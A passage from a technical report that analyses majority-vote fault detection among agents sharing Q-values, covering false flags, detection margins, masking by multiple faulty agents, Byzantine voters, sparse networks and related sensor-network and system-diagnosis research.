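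With a step size of 0.001, a single measurement hardly moves an estimate, which helps explain why each node took ten learning steps alone before sharing. The combined random error from independent measurements grows roughly with the square root of the number of measurements, so ten steps make the gaps about three times as wide as one step does. The ratio between the noisy node's errors and a normal node's stays the same, but the noisy node's errors are more likely to exceed a fixed threshold ζ.

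This experiment is good evidence that giving less weight to distant estimates helps against one node with unusually noisy data. It is much weaker evidence for the vote, which ignores the size of a difference. The fault is also mild, because the noisy node follows the rule and its errors fall on both sides of the truth.

### Later work

Nobody appears to have published a replication of the grid test. The closest follow-up is the 2021 journal article on distance weights by Shamsi, both original co-authors and Bagheri. Later research on faulty agents that share Q-values has mostly developed other defences. Xie and colleagues trim extreme reports, and Lee and Panagou cross-check copies of each value that arrive by different routes.

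The idea that agents with the same reward should have similar Q-values has since been used in software testing. *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents DisQ, a method that compares trained agents' Q-values at the start of an episode and uses the differences to choose which starting situations to test. DisQ helps developers find situations in which a team may fail to coordinate, but it doesn't try to identify a faulty member.

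### How much influence does a flagged agent keep?

With so little data, it helps to work out what the change of weights should achieve when the vote is right. The calculation below is not in the 2019 paper. Suppose that every honest agent has the same value Q for some move, and that experience always gives the same target r. The faulty agent always reports B, and each honest agent gives that report a weight w. In each round, learning first moves an honest agent's value to (1 − α)Q + αr. Averaging then gives

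new Q = (1 − w) · [(1 − α)Q + αr] + wB

The value stops changing when the new Q equals the old one, which happens at

Q = [(1 − w)αr + wB] / [1 − (1 − w)(1 − α)]

This is a weighted average of the truth r and the false report B. The share that belongs to B is w / [w + α(1 − w)]. It depends on how the weight of the faulty report compares with the weight of fresh experience. For a group of three, the shares are:

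| Learning rate α | Plain average (w = 0.333) | λ = 0.7 (w = 0.100) | λ = 0.9 (w = 0.033) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 38% | 12% | 4% |
| 0.7 | 42% | 14% | 5% |
| 0.1 | 83% | 53% | 26% |
| 0.01 | 98% | 92% | 78% |

At the learning rates in the published test, a correct flag removes at least about two thirds of the faulty agent's influence. If the correct value is 0.5 and the faulty agent reports 1, the honest agents settle at 0.69 under plain averaging and at 0.56 with λ = 0.7. So detection plausibly helped. In the table, lowering α from 0.8 to 0.7 barely changes the faulty agent's share, so the change in share doesn't explain the 13-point drop between cases 1 and 3.

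At low learning rates the benefit largely disappears. With α = 0.01 and λ = 0.7, the honest agents in the same example settle at 0.96, almost the same as without detection. To hold B's share to 12% at this learning rate, λ would have to be about 0.996. As α approaches zero, any fixed λ below 1 leaves the faulty agent in full control, just as the agent that never changes its values takes over an undefended group. Removing a flagged agent completely or raising λ as α falls would avoid this, but the published rule does neither.

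Keeping the learning rate high makes an agent's estimates noisy on slippery ice, because the same move can lead to different squares and its target therefore varies from one try to the next. For an agent learning alone with a constant α, the long-run variance of its estimate is α/(2 − α) times the variance of a single target. That ratio is 67% at α = 0.8 and 0.5% at α = 0.01. At the high rate, the estimate therefore depends mostly on the latest target. Pierré also uses a rate of 0.8, but turns the slipperiness off, so a move always has the same result.

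The table understates the faulty agent's influence because the formula assumes that both honest agents have just learned about the same move, and agents on different squares usually haven't. If only one of them has new experience of the move and the other reports a stored value, the new experience counts for less. At α = 0.8, the faulty agent's share then becomes 56% under plain averaging and 22% with λ = 0.7. The cut still helps a good deal, but it leaves the faulty agent with nearly twice the influence shown in the table.

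The target r is not really fixed either, because errors spread from each square to the ones before it, and the faulty agent's influence builds up along the path. The usual starting corner is 14 moves from the goal. On ice that isn't slippery, with the more favourable share of 12%, the fraction of the correct value that remains at that corner is 0.88^14, or about 16%. Under plain averaging it is about 0.1%.

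An agent can still choose good moves from distorted values, because it only needs to rank its options correctly. If the faulty agent reports zero for every move, it shrinks all the values but keeps their order, at least when there is no randomness. A high report is more dangerous because reaching the goal ends the episode, while an agent that keeps wandering can expect more of the inflated values. With α = 0.8 and γ = 0.97, a faulty agent that reports the same number for every move makes wandering look better than finishing once that number exceeds about 1.08. Detection raises this threshold only to 1.25 with λ = 0.7 and to 1.75 with λ = 0.9. A faulty agent that reported 2 for every move would therefore still keep the honest agents from the goal after they had correctly flagged it.

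## When does the vote accuse an honest agent or miss a faulty one?

Cutting a flagged agent's weight helps only if the vote has flagged the right agent, and with a margin of zero it often doesn't. In a fully connected group, an agent whose report is strictly the highest gets n − 1 votes, which is more than half of n in any group of three or more. The vote therefore flags that agent whether or not any agent is faulty. Shamsi and colleagues don't analyse this, and the calculations below are not in their paper.

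### A group with no faulty agent

Suppose three honest agents report 0.30, 0.35 and 0.40 for the same move. The first two both vote against the third, and two votes out of three are enough to flag it. With λ = 0.7, the third agent's weight falls to 0.10 and the group's average falls from 0.35 to 0.33. The vote would flag the same agent even if the reports were 0.349, 0.350 and 0.351.

One such round does little damage, but the errors don't cancel over time, because the rule always discounts the highest report. Suppose all three agents start each round with the same value, learn from targets that are right on average but vary with standard deviation s, and apply the flag every round. If the variation follows a normal distribution, the highest of the three new values exceeds the mean of the other two by 1.27 standard deviations on average. The vote lowers the average of the three values by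 λ/3 of that gap. With λ = 0.7, the honest agents settle about 0.3s below the correct value. The learning rate doesn't affect this result because it scales the random differences and the correction from new experience equally. If s is 0.2, the bias is 0.06, which is tolerable in a game whose values run up to 1, though the vote brings no benefit to offset it when no agent is faulty.

There are two exceptions. A group of two never flags anyone, because one vote is not more than half of two. Nobody names anyone when all the reports are equal, as they are while every table still holds zeros.

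### A broken agent that reports too little

Now suppose the honest agents report 0.30 and 0.35, and the third agent has crashed and reports 0. Neither honest agent names it. The agent at 0.30 names the one at 0.35, and so does the broken agent if it still runs the accusation step. The vote therefore flags the honest agent at 0.35. (If the broken agent no longer sends accusations, the agent at 0.35 gets only one vote and the weights stay equal.)

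The false flag makes the average less accurate than it would be without a vote, because the broken agent gets half of the weight that the flagged agent loses. The broken agent's weight rises from 0.33 to 0.45. The honest agents alone would average 0.325. Plain averaging gives 0.217 and the vote gives 0.17, so the vote increases the error by more than 40%.

The harm lasts if, in every round, chance puts one of the two honest agents slightly ahead of the other. At α = 0.8, the earlier balance formula gives an agent stuck at 0 a 38% share in the honest agents' long-run values under plain averaging. With the vote, its share is 51%.

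### The agent that learns first

Values in the grid game start at zero and rise as agents find the goal. While they rise, the agent that has learned the most tends to report the highest value.

Suppose the ice is not slippery and one agent of three reaches the goal for the first time. With α = 0.8, its value for the last move rises from 0 to 0.8. The other two still report 0, so both vote that it is faulty. Plain averaging would give 0.27, but the weighted average after the vote is only 0.08. The agent that reached the goal applies the same weights to its own table, so it also discards nine tenths of what it just learned.

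If only this agent keeps reaching the goal, and all three agents adopt the average each time, the group's value passes 0.5 after three arrivals with plain averaging and after nine with the vote. The waiting period would delay this effect, but this agent may well still be ahead when it ends.

The opposite happens if the tables start too high. *Constant Stepsize Q-learning* (Zhang and Xie, 2024) starts every entry 10 above its correct value in its single-learner experiments. In a group that started this way, values would fall with experience, and the highest report would tend to come from the agent that had learned least. Discounting that agent would speed up learning. The vote's early effect on a group with no faulty agent, whether helpful or harmful, therefore depends partly on an arbitrary choice of starting values.

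Sensor networks have a similar problem when an event such as contamination spreads through the area they monitor, because working sensors on opposite sides of its front give different readings. *Localized Fault-Tolerant Event Boundary Detection in Sensor Networks*, by Ding, Chen and colleagues, aims to identify both faulty sensors and the edge of an event in the same network. Knowledge of the goal spreads backwards through Q-tables in much the same way, and at different speeds for different agents.

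### Ten steps of evidence

Waiting for ten steps of evidence should remove some of the flags raised by chance. As before, an agent must be highest in at least six of the ten steps if the group counts flags, and in at least eight if it pools accusations.

Assume first that the steps are independent. In a healthy group of three, each agent has a one-in-three chance of being highest at each step. An agent stuck at 0 is never highest, so the two honest agents each lead half the time. An agent with very large random errors, above and below the truth equally often, is highest in about half the steps. The chances of a flag in one ten-step window are then:

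| Group of three | Agent flagged | Highest in at least 6 steps | Highest in at least 8 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| All honest | An honest one | 23% | 1% |
| One stuck at 0 | An honest one | 75% | 11% |
| One stuck at 0 | The faulty one | 0% | 0% |
| One with very large random errors | An honest one | 4% | 0.1% |
| One with very large random errors | The faulty one | 38% | 5% |

The stricter count rarely flags an agent in a healthy group, but it catches the noisy agent in only one window in twenty. Neither count ever catches the agent stuck at 0.

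A longer window or a larger group would also reduce false flags. With a simple majority of steps, a group of three healthy agents flags one of its members in 11% of 20-step windows and 1.5% of 50-step windows. In ten-step windows, the rate is 3% for five agents and 0.15% for ten.

But the steps are not independent, because an agent keeps its stored Q-value for a move until it next updates it. An agent that is ahead on one square is also likely to be ahead on the squares that lead there, because its higher value feeds into its values for those squares. Suppose the leader of a healthy group of three stays in front from one step to the next 80% of the time, and otherwise each of the other two is equally likely to take over. Under the six-step count, the vote then flags someone in 75% of windows, instead of 23%. If the same agent leads throughout, the vote flags it in every window. A window helps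 only if it is long compared with how long one agent stays ahead. Agents stay ahead longest early in training, when false flags do the most damage.

### A margin in both directions

The accusation rule needs two changes. Agents should compare distances, so that a report counts as suspicious if it is too low as well as too high, and they should ignore distances smaller than a margin δ. Without the margin, three honest agents still produce a flag, because the middle agent names whichever of the other two is farther away, and the remaining agent names the same one. An agent stuck at 0 still goes unflagged if the comparison is one-sided, even with a margin.

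The margin δ can be set from the spread of honest estimates. If each honest value has an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation σ, the difference between two of them has a standard deviation of 1.41σ. With δ at three times that, or 4.24σ, only 0.27% of honest pairs differ by more than the margin. False flags are rarer, because an agent's value has to differ from both of the others by more than δ. In a healthy group of three this happens in about one step in 2,000, whereas a zero margin gives a flag at nearly every step.

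With σ = 0.03, the margin is 0.13 and the vote is correct in both examples. When the reports are 0.30, 0.35 and 0.40, no two differ by more than 0.10, so no agent accuses another. When the reports are 0, 0.30 and 0.35, both honest agents accuse the agent that reported 0. With λ = 0.7, the average is then 0.29, close to the honest average of 0.325.

A margin also makes the window more useful. Suppose the group halves the margin to 2.12σ to catch smaller errors. It would then flag an honest agent in 11% of single steps. If the steps were independent, the same agent would fall outside the margin in six of ten steps only about once in 750,000 windows. But if honest differences persisted throughout the window, the rate would stay near 11%.

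The group could estimate σ by measuring the spread while every agent is known to work, but the spread changes as learning proceeds. It could instead use the median distance between pairs of agents at each stage. In a group of ten, only 9 of the 45 pairs include any one agent, so a single faulty agent barely affects the median. In a group of three, the faulty agent belongs to two of the three pairs and can inflate the margin used to detect it.

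Honest agents' Q-values also may not follow a normal distribution. Zhang and Xie proved that in Q-learning with a constant, sufficiently small learning rate, the values keep oscillating around a mean instead of settling at a point. They also proved that the average of one agent's values over a long run is approximately normal. Agents could therefore compare running averages instead of their latest values. Averages have a much smaller spread, which allows a smaller margin, but they respond more slowly when an agent breaks.

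Averaging doesn't remove every difference between honest agents. Zhang and Xie show that the mean has an error roughly proportional to the learning rate, which also depends on the task and on how the agent explores. In their simulations of a slippery 4×4 grid, the remaining errors at learning rates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 followed this pattern. Agents that start in different places, as in the test of Shamsi and colleagues, also collect different experience. Without sharing, their averages could differ permanently even if they all work correctly and have the same reward. Sharing should narrow this gap, but the margin must still be larger than the difference that remains.

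### What can hide inside the margin?

A margin also gives a faulty agent room to mislead the others without being noticed. The worst case is an agent that watches the honest values and always reports δ more than they do, or slightly less to be safe. Let w be the weight of its report. In each round, averaging raises the honest values by wδ, and learning pulls them back towards a fixed target by α times their current error. The two effects balance when

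error = wδ / α

The margin limits the gap between the false report and the honest values at any moment, but not how far they all move together. With w = 1/3, the error can reach 0.4δ at α = 0.8, 3.3δ at α = 0.1 and 33δ at α = 0.01.

A lower learning rate also makes honest values less noisy, so the group can use a smaller margin. In the best case, all the agents hold the same value before each round of learning and differ afterwards only because of their latest experience. Their spread is σ = αs, where s is the standard deviation of a single target. In a less favourable case, their stored values have drifted apart as much as if each agent had learned alone, and the spread is σ = s·√(α/(2 − α)). The table uses a margin of 4.24σ in both cases and gives the undetected agent a weight of one third.

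| Learning rate α | Margin, values merged every round | Possible error | Margin, values drift separately | Possible error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 3.39s | 1.4s | 3.46s | 1.4s |
| 0.1 | 0.42s | 1.4s | 0.97s | 3.2s |
| 0.01 | 0.04s | 1.4s | 0.30s | 10s |

Slower learning doesn't reduce the possible error in the best case, and makes it much larger in the other case. If s is 0.2, even the best case allows an error of 0.28, which is large for values between 0 and 1.

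These figures leave out the errors that build up from state to state. If every entry gets the same push in a task that never ends, the total error is 1/(1 − γ) times larger, or about 33 times with γ = 0.97. An agent on the grid accumulates less error because the game ends at the goal.

An accidental fault can stay inside the margin too. Suppose a faulty sensor adds 0.3 to every reward, but its agent otherwise follows the rule. If all three agents hold the same value before learning, the faulty agent's report is higher than the others by only α × 0.3. At α = 0.1 the gap is 0.03 and could easily pass as noise. Yet the group's values settle 0.1 too high, since one target in three is 0.3 too high. Comparing Q-values is a weak test for faulty rewards, because a low learning rate shrinks the difference between reports but not the final error.

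The vote can miss even the agent with the frozen table, because averaging has already drawn the honest agents' values towards the frozen one by the time the group compares them. In a group of three under plain averaging, the gap between the frozen value and the honest agents' newly learned values settles at 92% of the frozen value's error when the learning rate α is 0.8, 25% when α is 0.1, and 3% when α is 0.01. So if the correct value is 0.5 and the faulty agent is stuck at 0, honest agents with α = 0.01 report about 0.015, and a vote with any margin above that misses the fault.

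Agents could avoid this by keeping a second table that they never average and comparing those tables instead. Once the others had learned, the frozen agent's table would differ from theirs by the full 0.5. This should work well for detecting a crashed program, but it would not stop a lying agent, which could send a plausible private table along with a false shared one. Each agent would also have to learn enough alone to make the comparison meaningful, and sharing was supposed to reduce the experience it needed.

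### Margins that shrink as agents agree

A fixed margin has to be wide enough for the start of learning, when honest agents disagree most, and it stays that wide after they have converged. *Resilient Distributed Estimation Through Adversary Detection* (Chen, Kar and Moura, 2017) uses a threshold that shrinks over time. The problem it studies is simpler than Q-learning. A network of agents estimates a fixed list of unknown numbers, such as the coordinates of a target, from noisy measurements. Each agent may be able to measure only some of the numbers, so the agents need one another's estimates.

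At each step, an agent moves its estimate towards its neighbours' estimates with weight β and towards the average of all its own measurements so far with weight α. Both weights are constant. It then computes the distance between its estimate and each neighbour's. If any distance exceeds the current threshold, it raises an alarm and never withdraws it. The threshold δ(t) follows a fixed schedule:

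δ(t + 1) = (1 − ρ) · δ(t) + 2αK / (t + 1)^τ

The first term is an initial threshold, large enough to cover any disagreement between honest agents at the start, that decays over time. The rate ρ depends on the network and the sensors, and is low enough that the threshold decays no faster than the honest agents' initial errors. The second term allows for measurement noise, and the constant K sets the size of that allowance. The noise in an average of t measurements shrinks roughly as 1/√t, and this term shrinks a little more slowly because τ is below one half.

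Chen and colleagues prove that if every agent is honest, the probability that any of them ever raises an alarm is at most a constant divided by K². This bound holds however long the run is, and doubling K cuts it to a quarter. The constant grows with the total measurement noise and with τ.

The other guarantee is that an undetected attack causes no lasting error. It holds when the honest agents form a connected network and their combined measurements are enough to determine all the unknown numbers. If no honest agent ever raises an alarm, all their estimates then converge to the correct values with probability one, even if the adversaries know those values and send different messages to different neighbours.

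Like the formula wδ/α, the proof balances a neighbour's influence against the agent's own measurements. An undetected neighbour can move an honest agent's estimate by at most βδ(t) per step, which shrinks to zero, while the agent's own measurements keep the constant weight α. A fixed threshold would leave a permanent error because the neighbour's influence would not shrink.

The measurement condition is essential because if the honest agents can't determine some number without the adversaries, the adversaries can behave exactly as honest agents would if that number were different. Chen and colleagues show this in a simulation with 500 agents locating a target in three dimensions, where 160 agents measure its height and the rest measure its other two coordinates. When all 160 were adversarial, they led everyone to a wrong height and no agent raised an alarm. When only 80 were adversarial and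 tried the same thing, the honest agents still made wrong estimates but raised alarms. When the 80 adversaries stayed within the threshold, there was no alarm and the estimates converged to the right position.

The threshold's usefulness depends on how fast it falls. With this simulation's settings, it starts at about 22,000 metres, although the target is at most 500 metres from the origin, so it rules out almost nothing for the first few hundred steps. It falls to about 250 metres after 500 steps, 4.5 after 1,000 and 1.6 after 1,500.

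The settings Chen and colleagues use also provide no formal protection against false alarms, because with K = 4 their bound on the false-alarm probability is more than 17,000. They acknowledge that the bound is very loose. It gets near zero only when K is 1,000 or more, but in repeated simulations values up to 8 were enough to make false alarms rare. Anyone using the method would probably have to choose K by simulation, as they did.

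The method only signals that an attack has occurred, so it doesn't replace the vote. It doesn't reduce any agent's weight, and the honest agents' estimates stayed wrong in the simulation with alarms. It also assumes that adversaries never raise false alarms. A majority vote would add protection against false alarms, since a single false accusation can't flag anyone in a group of three or more.

With a constant learning rate, the margin in Q-learning can't safely shrink to zero in the same way, because the honest values keep oscillating. Agents in the network problem can average away their noise because the quantities they measure never change, but a Q-learning target changes as the Q-table does.

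Decaying rates are more promising. In QD-learning, the learning weight α and the agreement weight β both shrink, and the differences between honest agents eventually vanish. But the theorem of Kar and colleagues doesn't give the speed at which they vanish, which is needed to set a margin schedule.

A rough calculation suggests that the idea could work, at least when all agents have the same reward. Random differences between honest agents build up through α and shrink through β, so their typical size is proportional to α/√β. With a margin δ of that size, a faulty neighbour can cause an error of about βδ/α, which is proportional to √β and so goes to zero. In the earlier example, where α falls as 1/k and β as 1/k^0.4, the margin could shrink as 1/k^0.8, but the possible error would shrink only as 1/k^0.2. After ten thousand visits to the same state and action, the error could still be about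 a sixth of its initial size. This order-of-magnitude argument is not a proof, and it ignores errors that spread from one state to another.

If β stays constant, as in plain averaging, the possible error doesn't shrink. This agrees with the table, where the best case is 1.4s at every learning rate. Shamsi and colleagues' vote uses constant weights, so even a well-chosen shrinking margin would leave an error that a careful liar could exploit.

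### The sensor-network rule of 2006

Fault detection by neighbour comparison used explicit margins long before the 2019 vote. Jinran Chen, Kher and Somani published such a rule for sensor networks in 2006, and Jiang's refinement of it was given earlier in this report as an example of a two-stage vote. *An Uncertainty-Based Distributed Fault Detection Mechanism for Wireless Sensor Networks* (Yang, Gao and colleagues, 2014) describes the original rule in detail. Like Jiang's version, the original rule has two thresholds, θ₁ for the difference between two neighbours' readings and θ₂ for the change in that difference.

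The two accounts of the rule disagree on how the thresholds combine. According to Yang and colleagues, two sensors fail their mutual test only if the difference between them exceeds θ₁ and the change in that difference exceeds θ₂. In Jiang's version, either is enough. Once the honest values have levelled off, an agent with a frozen table stays at a large but steady distance from them. It would fail only under Jiang's version, which is therefore the safer choice for Q-values.

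The provisional labels, here "likely faulty" and "likely good", work as in Jiang's version, but the final verdict differs. Each sensor counts the likely good neighbours that agree with it and subtracts the number that disagree. It is good if the result is at least half the number of all its neighbours. (Jiang describes the subtraction the other way round, which must be a slip, because agreement would then count against a sensor.) In the account of Yang and colleagues, a sensor that falls short of this threshold is undetermined. It then looks for a neighbour already found to be good and takes its verdict from their mutual test.

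The second stage is strict because the required score is half the number of all neighbours, including the likely faulty ones. A working sensor with five neighbours, two of them faulty, needs a score of three, so all three working neighbours must be labelled likely good and agree with it. If one of them is labelled likely faulty, the score is two and the sensor fails the test. Jiang's refinement compares only the likely good neighbours with one another. With five neighbours on average and 30% of sensors faulty, Jiang calculates that the original rule classifies 87.3% of sensors correctly and the refined rule 96.4%. With 20 neighbours, the figures are 97.6% and 100%.

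These percentages don't show how to choose θ₁ and θ₂, because Jiang's formulas assume the thresholds are perfect. Two working sensors always pass their test, a working and a faulty one always fail it, and two faulty ones always pass. For Q-values, choosing the thresholds is harder than designing the voting logic. Neighbouring thermometers should agree to within a degree or so all day, so one threshold can serve the whole network. But Q-values rise at different times in different states, so a margin wide enough for a square where agents are still learning may be too wide for one where they have finished.

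In the earlier examples, the 2006 rule avoids the main mistake of the 2019 vote because it doesn't have to pick a worst agent. With θ₁ = 0.1 and steady readings, the honest reports of 0.30, 0.35 and 0.40 all pass their mutual tests, so the rule classifies all three agents as good. But it shares the weakness of Jiang's rule in groups of three, so it can't resolve the case of 0, 0.30 and 0.35, which the 2019 vote can resolve with a two-sided margin.

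Yang and colleagues also describe a simpler test from the sensor literature, which compares each reading with the median of its neighbours' readings and treats a large difference in either direction as a fault. Suppose a faulty agent is at 0 and two honest agents are at 0.30 and 0.35. The faulty agent is 0.325 from the median of the other two, while the honest agents are 0.125 and 0.20 from their neighbours' medians, so a margin between 0.20 and 0.325 would single out the faulty agent. With more agents, the median hardly moves when one fails, so the margin can be much smaller.

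Yang and colleagues mainly address ties, when as many neighbours agree with a sensor as disagree. In their example, Jiang's rule marks a working sensor as faulty because one likely good neighbour agrees with it and another doesn't. They break such ties by comparing the sensor with its own history. A temperature reading, for instance, should be close to the one taken at the same time the day before. An agent that has finished learning could use the same check on its Q-values. During learning, the check would count against honest agents, whose values change most when they have just discovered something, and would pass an agent with a frozen table, whose values match its history exactly.

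## What happens with several faulty agents or a sparse network?

Shamsi and colleagues work out and test the vote only for one faulty agent in a fully connected group. They say the results "could be generalized to more complex situations", and elsewhere argue that an analysis of one damaged node extends easily to several because their model of sharing is linear. Errors do combine linearly under fixed weights, so if two agents each add an error to a plain average, the total error is the sum of the two effects. But the vote isn't linear, because each agent picks out the highest report and the group compares a count with a threshold. The outcome for one faulty agent therefore depends on what all the others report, and a second faulty agent or a missing link can change it completely. Shamsi and colleagues don't test either case, and most of the calculations below are not in the literature.

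### One faulty agent hides another

Suppose five fully connected agents report 0.30, 0.32, 0.35, 0.70 and 0.90 for the same move, and the last two are faulty. Each agent names only the highest report, so the other four name the agent at 0.90. No agent names the one at 0.70, although its report is at least twice as high as any non-faulty agent's.

With λ = 0.7, the flagged agent's weight falls from 0.20 to 0.06, while the hidden agent's weight and each honest agent's weight rise to 0.235. The average drops from 0.51 to 0.45, but the honest agents alone would average 0.32. The vote therefore removes only about a third of the error, compared with 70% in the earlier example with one faulty agent in three. The long-run effect is weaker still. By the balance formula used earlier, at α = 0.8, two faulty agents that never change their reports have a combined share of 45% in the honest agents' values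 under plain averaging and 34% with the vote. At α = 0.1, the shares are 87% and 81%.

Waiting doesn't expose the second faulty agent, because the flagged agent keeps reporting the highest value. If the group excluded the flagged agent from the comparison and voted again, the agent at 0.70 would get three votes out of four. With a margin of zero, though, a third vote would flag the honest agent at 0.35, and the voting would end only when two agents were left. A margin of 0.1 would end the voting after the second vote, before it flagged an honest agent.

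Statisticians call this kind of problem masking. NIST's *Extreme Studentized Deviate Test*, a manual page from the US standards institute, explains that a test for a single outlier can fail if there are two or more, because the extra outliers distort the test. The standard test for one outlier divides the largest distance from the mean by the standard deviation, which every outlier inflates. Applied to the reports 0.30, 0.32, 0.35 and 0.90, it flags 0.90 at the 5% level. With 0.70 added, it flags none of the reports.

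A vote with a two-sided margin can fail in the same way. Suppose three honest agents report 0.30, 0.32 and 0.35, and two faulty agents report 0 and 0.65. The margin is 0.1, and each agent names the agent whose report is furthest from its own. The agents at 0.30 and 0.32 name the one at 0.65, but the agent at 0.35 names the one at 0. If the faulty agents name nobody, the votes split two to one. A group of five needs three votes for a flag, so neither faulty agent is flagged, although both of their reports are far outside every honest agent's margin.

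Letting each agent name exactly two suspects would solve this example, but if only one agent were faulty, each agent would have to accuse at least one honest neighbour. NIST calls this swamping. A better rule is for each agent to accuse every neighbour outside its margin. In the last example, each faulty agent would then get three accusations, and an honest agent would get at most two, both from the faulty agents.

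### Faulty agents have votes too

Suppose a group of three uses a two-sided margin of 0.13. Two honest agents, A and B, report 0.28 and 0.42, just outside the margin, so each accuses the other. The faulty agent C reports 0.35, which is within the margin of both. If C followed the rule, it would accuse nobody, and one vote against each of A and B would flag neither. But C can accuse B anyway, and two votes out of three are enough to flag B. With λ = 0.7, B's weight then falls to 0.10 and C's rises to 0.45.

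With the margin suggested earlier, C would get such a chance about once in 370 steps, whereas a group of three honest agents produces a false flag about once in 2,000 steps. A window of several steps would filter out most isolated chances, but not persistent differences between honest agents.

A Byzantine agent can do more damage. C can tell A that it accuses B, and tell B that it accuses A. A then counts two votes against B, and B counts two against A. Each honest agent cuts the other's weight to 0.10 and gives C 0.45, as much as it gives itself. A and B can't resolve this by telling each other what C said. If B tells A that C accused A, A can't tell whether C sent conflicting accusations or B is lying. Lamport, Shostak and Pease proved that with unsigned messages, three agents can't reliably reach agreement if one is Byzantine, and that at least 3F + 1 agents are needed to reach agreement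 despite F Byzantine agents. If the agents broadcast by radio, C can't send conflicting accusations.

Majority voting has the least room for error in a group of 2F + 1 agents with F of them faulty, where a majority is F + 1. The honest agents can flag a faulty one only if all of them accuse it, so a single abstention prevents the flag. The faulty agents can flag an honest one if a single honest agent mistakenly joins them. Larger groups with the same number of faulty agents have more room for error. With two faulty agents in ten, a flag takes six votes. The honest agents have eight, and the faulty ones would need four honest agents to make the same mistake.

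### The limit for mutual testing

An observer who has only the agents' verdicts needs an honest majority, however the verdicts are counted. *On the Connection Assignment Problem of Diagnosable Systems* (Preparata, Metze and Chien, 1966) studies computers built from units that test one another. A working unit's test is always right, but a faulty unit's test can give any result. An observer sees all the results, knows that at most F units are faulty, and has to work out which ones.

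Preparata and colleagues prove that identifying all the faulty units at once takes at least 2F + 1 units, and that at least F others must test each unit. If every unit tests every other, 2F + 1 units are enough.

An example with four units, two of them faulty, shows the reason for the lower limit. Suppose units 1 and 2 pass each other and fail units 3 and 4, while 3 and 4 pass each other and fail 1 and 2. The test results would be the same whichever pair was faulty. Four agents that report 0.3, 0.3, 0.9 and 0.9 produce the same ambiguity.

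With 2F + 1 units, the observer looks for a closed loop of at least F + 1 units in which each passes the next. At most F units are faulty, so at least one unit in the loop works. Its verdict on the next unit is right, so that unit works too, and so on round the loop. Every unit in the loop therefore works, and any one of them can identify every faulty unit.

Fewer tests are needed if the observer can make repairs one at a time. In a ring of five units, each of which tests only the next, the results always identify a single faulty unit, but if two units are faulty, the results may not identify both. For example, if unit 5 reports that unit 1 is faulty, unit 1 reports that unit 2 is faulty, and all the other tests pass, then unit 1 must be faulty, but its report on unit 2 is unreliable, so unit 2 could be faulty or sound. Preparata and colleagues show that the five results always identify at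 least one faulty unit, so the observer can replace it and test again. Finding both at once takes ten tests. Repairing one unit at a time is like excluding the agent at 0.90 and voting again, except that here the first verdict is guaranteed to be correct.

*A Distributed System-level Diagnosis Model for the Implementation of Unreliable Failure Detectors* (Duarte, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2022) points out that the 1960s model already allowed what we would now call Byzantine faults, though it was not designed with an attacker in mind. The paper also describes how later work relaxed the model's other assumptions. A 1984 model removed the central observer by having units collect one another's results, and more recent work allows working units to make mistakes.

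The second change matters more for Q-values. Comparing two agents' values shows that they disagree but not which one is wrong, and honest agents sometimes disagree by chance. The vote therefore needs at least 2F + 1 agents, but having that many doesn't guarantee a correct result. The published test used three agents, the smallest group that can identify one faulty member.

### Which agents can hear the suspect?

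So far every agent has received every report. If some links are missing, an agent can accuse only a neighbour whose value it receives. When agent i counts the votes against a suspect X, only the members of its neighbourhood that receive X's value directly can have voted, so they must make up more than half of the neighbourhood for a majority to accuse X. If agent i is itself a neighbour of X, more than half of its other neighbours must also be neighbours of X.

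On a ring of four or more agents, where each agent is linked to the one on either side, an agent i that averages X's reports can never flag X, however wrong those reports are. Agent i has one other neighbour, which doesn't hear X, so i counts only its own vote and needs two. On a square grid, where each agent is linked to the agents above, below, left and right of it, none of i's three other neighbours hears X, so i has one vote of the three it needs. The same holds in any network in which no two linked agents share a neighbour.

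There is one curious exception. All of X's neighbours hear X, so X can count a majority against itself. It then cuts its own weight in its own average, which is helpful if X has a noisy sensor but otherwise follows the rule. If X has a frozen table or is lying, nothing changes. (If an agent's own accusation counted twice, as in the printed formula, every agent on a ring could flag a neighbour on its own, which would make the vote pointless.)

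Random networks do little better unless they are dense. In a random network of 50 agents with about five neighbours each, if two agents are linked, each of the first agent's other neighbours has about a 10% chance of also hearing the second. In a random network of 100 agents with about twenty neighbours each, that chance is about 20%. An agent could flag a given neighbour in about 1% of cases in the smaller network and in well under 1% in the larger. Shamsi and colleagues report that their distance weights for noisy sensors helped in sparse networks as well as dense ones, but with those weights each node judges its neighbours on its own, so the result doesn't carry over to the vote.

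Agents that communicate by radio are better placed, because agents close to each other tend to hear the same others. If agents are spread evenly over a plane and hear everyone within a fixed range, on average 59% of an agent's other neighbours also hear its neighbour X. The share falls below half when X is farther away than about 81% of the range. About a third of X's neighbours are that far away, so those neighbours typically couldn't flag X even if everyone who heard X agreed it was faulty.

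Small neighbourhoods are also more likely to contain a faulty majority by chance, even if most agents in the network work correctly. If each agent is faulty independently with the same probability, the chance that at least three of an agent's five neighbours are faulty is 0.9% when that probability is 10%, 5.8% when it is 20%, and 16% when it is 30%. Accuracy falls similarly in Jiang's calculations for the 2006 sensor-network rule. With five neighbours on average, the rule classifies 99.8% of sensors correctly if 10% are faulty, 96.2% if 20% are, and the 87.3% mentioned earlier if 30% are.

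### Checking a neighbour's arithmetic

Agents can make up for some missing links by relaying their neighbours' messages. *Secure Consensus with Distributed Detection via Two-hop Communication* (Yuan and Ishii, 2021) uses these messages for a more precise test than comparing values. Instead of learning from rewards, each agent starts with a number and repeatedly averages it with its neighbours' numbers until all the agents agree. Anyone who knows the numbers going into an agent's average can therefore calculate its next value and check whether the agent reported it correctly.

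In each round, an agent broadcasts its new value, the values it used to compute it, and a list of the agents it has identified as faulty. In one example, agent 2 has the value 10 and its neighbours, agents 1, 3, 7 and 9, have 8, 4, 9 and 6. Its next value must be the average of these five values, 37/5, or 7.4. If it reports 9 instead, any neighbour can see that the arithmetic is wrong.

An agent trying to avoid detection would also falsify the inputs it reports. If agent 2 reports that agent 7 sent 17 instead of 9, the average comes out at exactly 9. Agent 3 can detect this only if it has the value agent 7 actually sent. It may have received that value directly from agent 7. If not, it collects the copies that its neighbours relay and accepts the value that more than half of them agree on.

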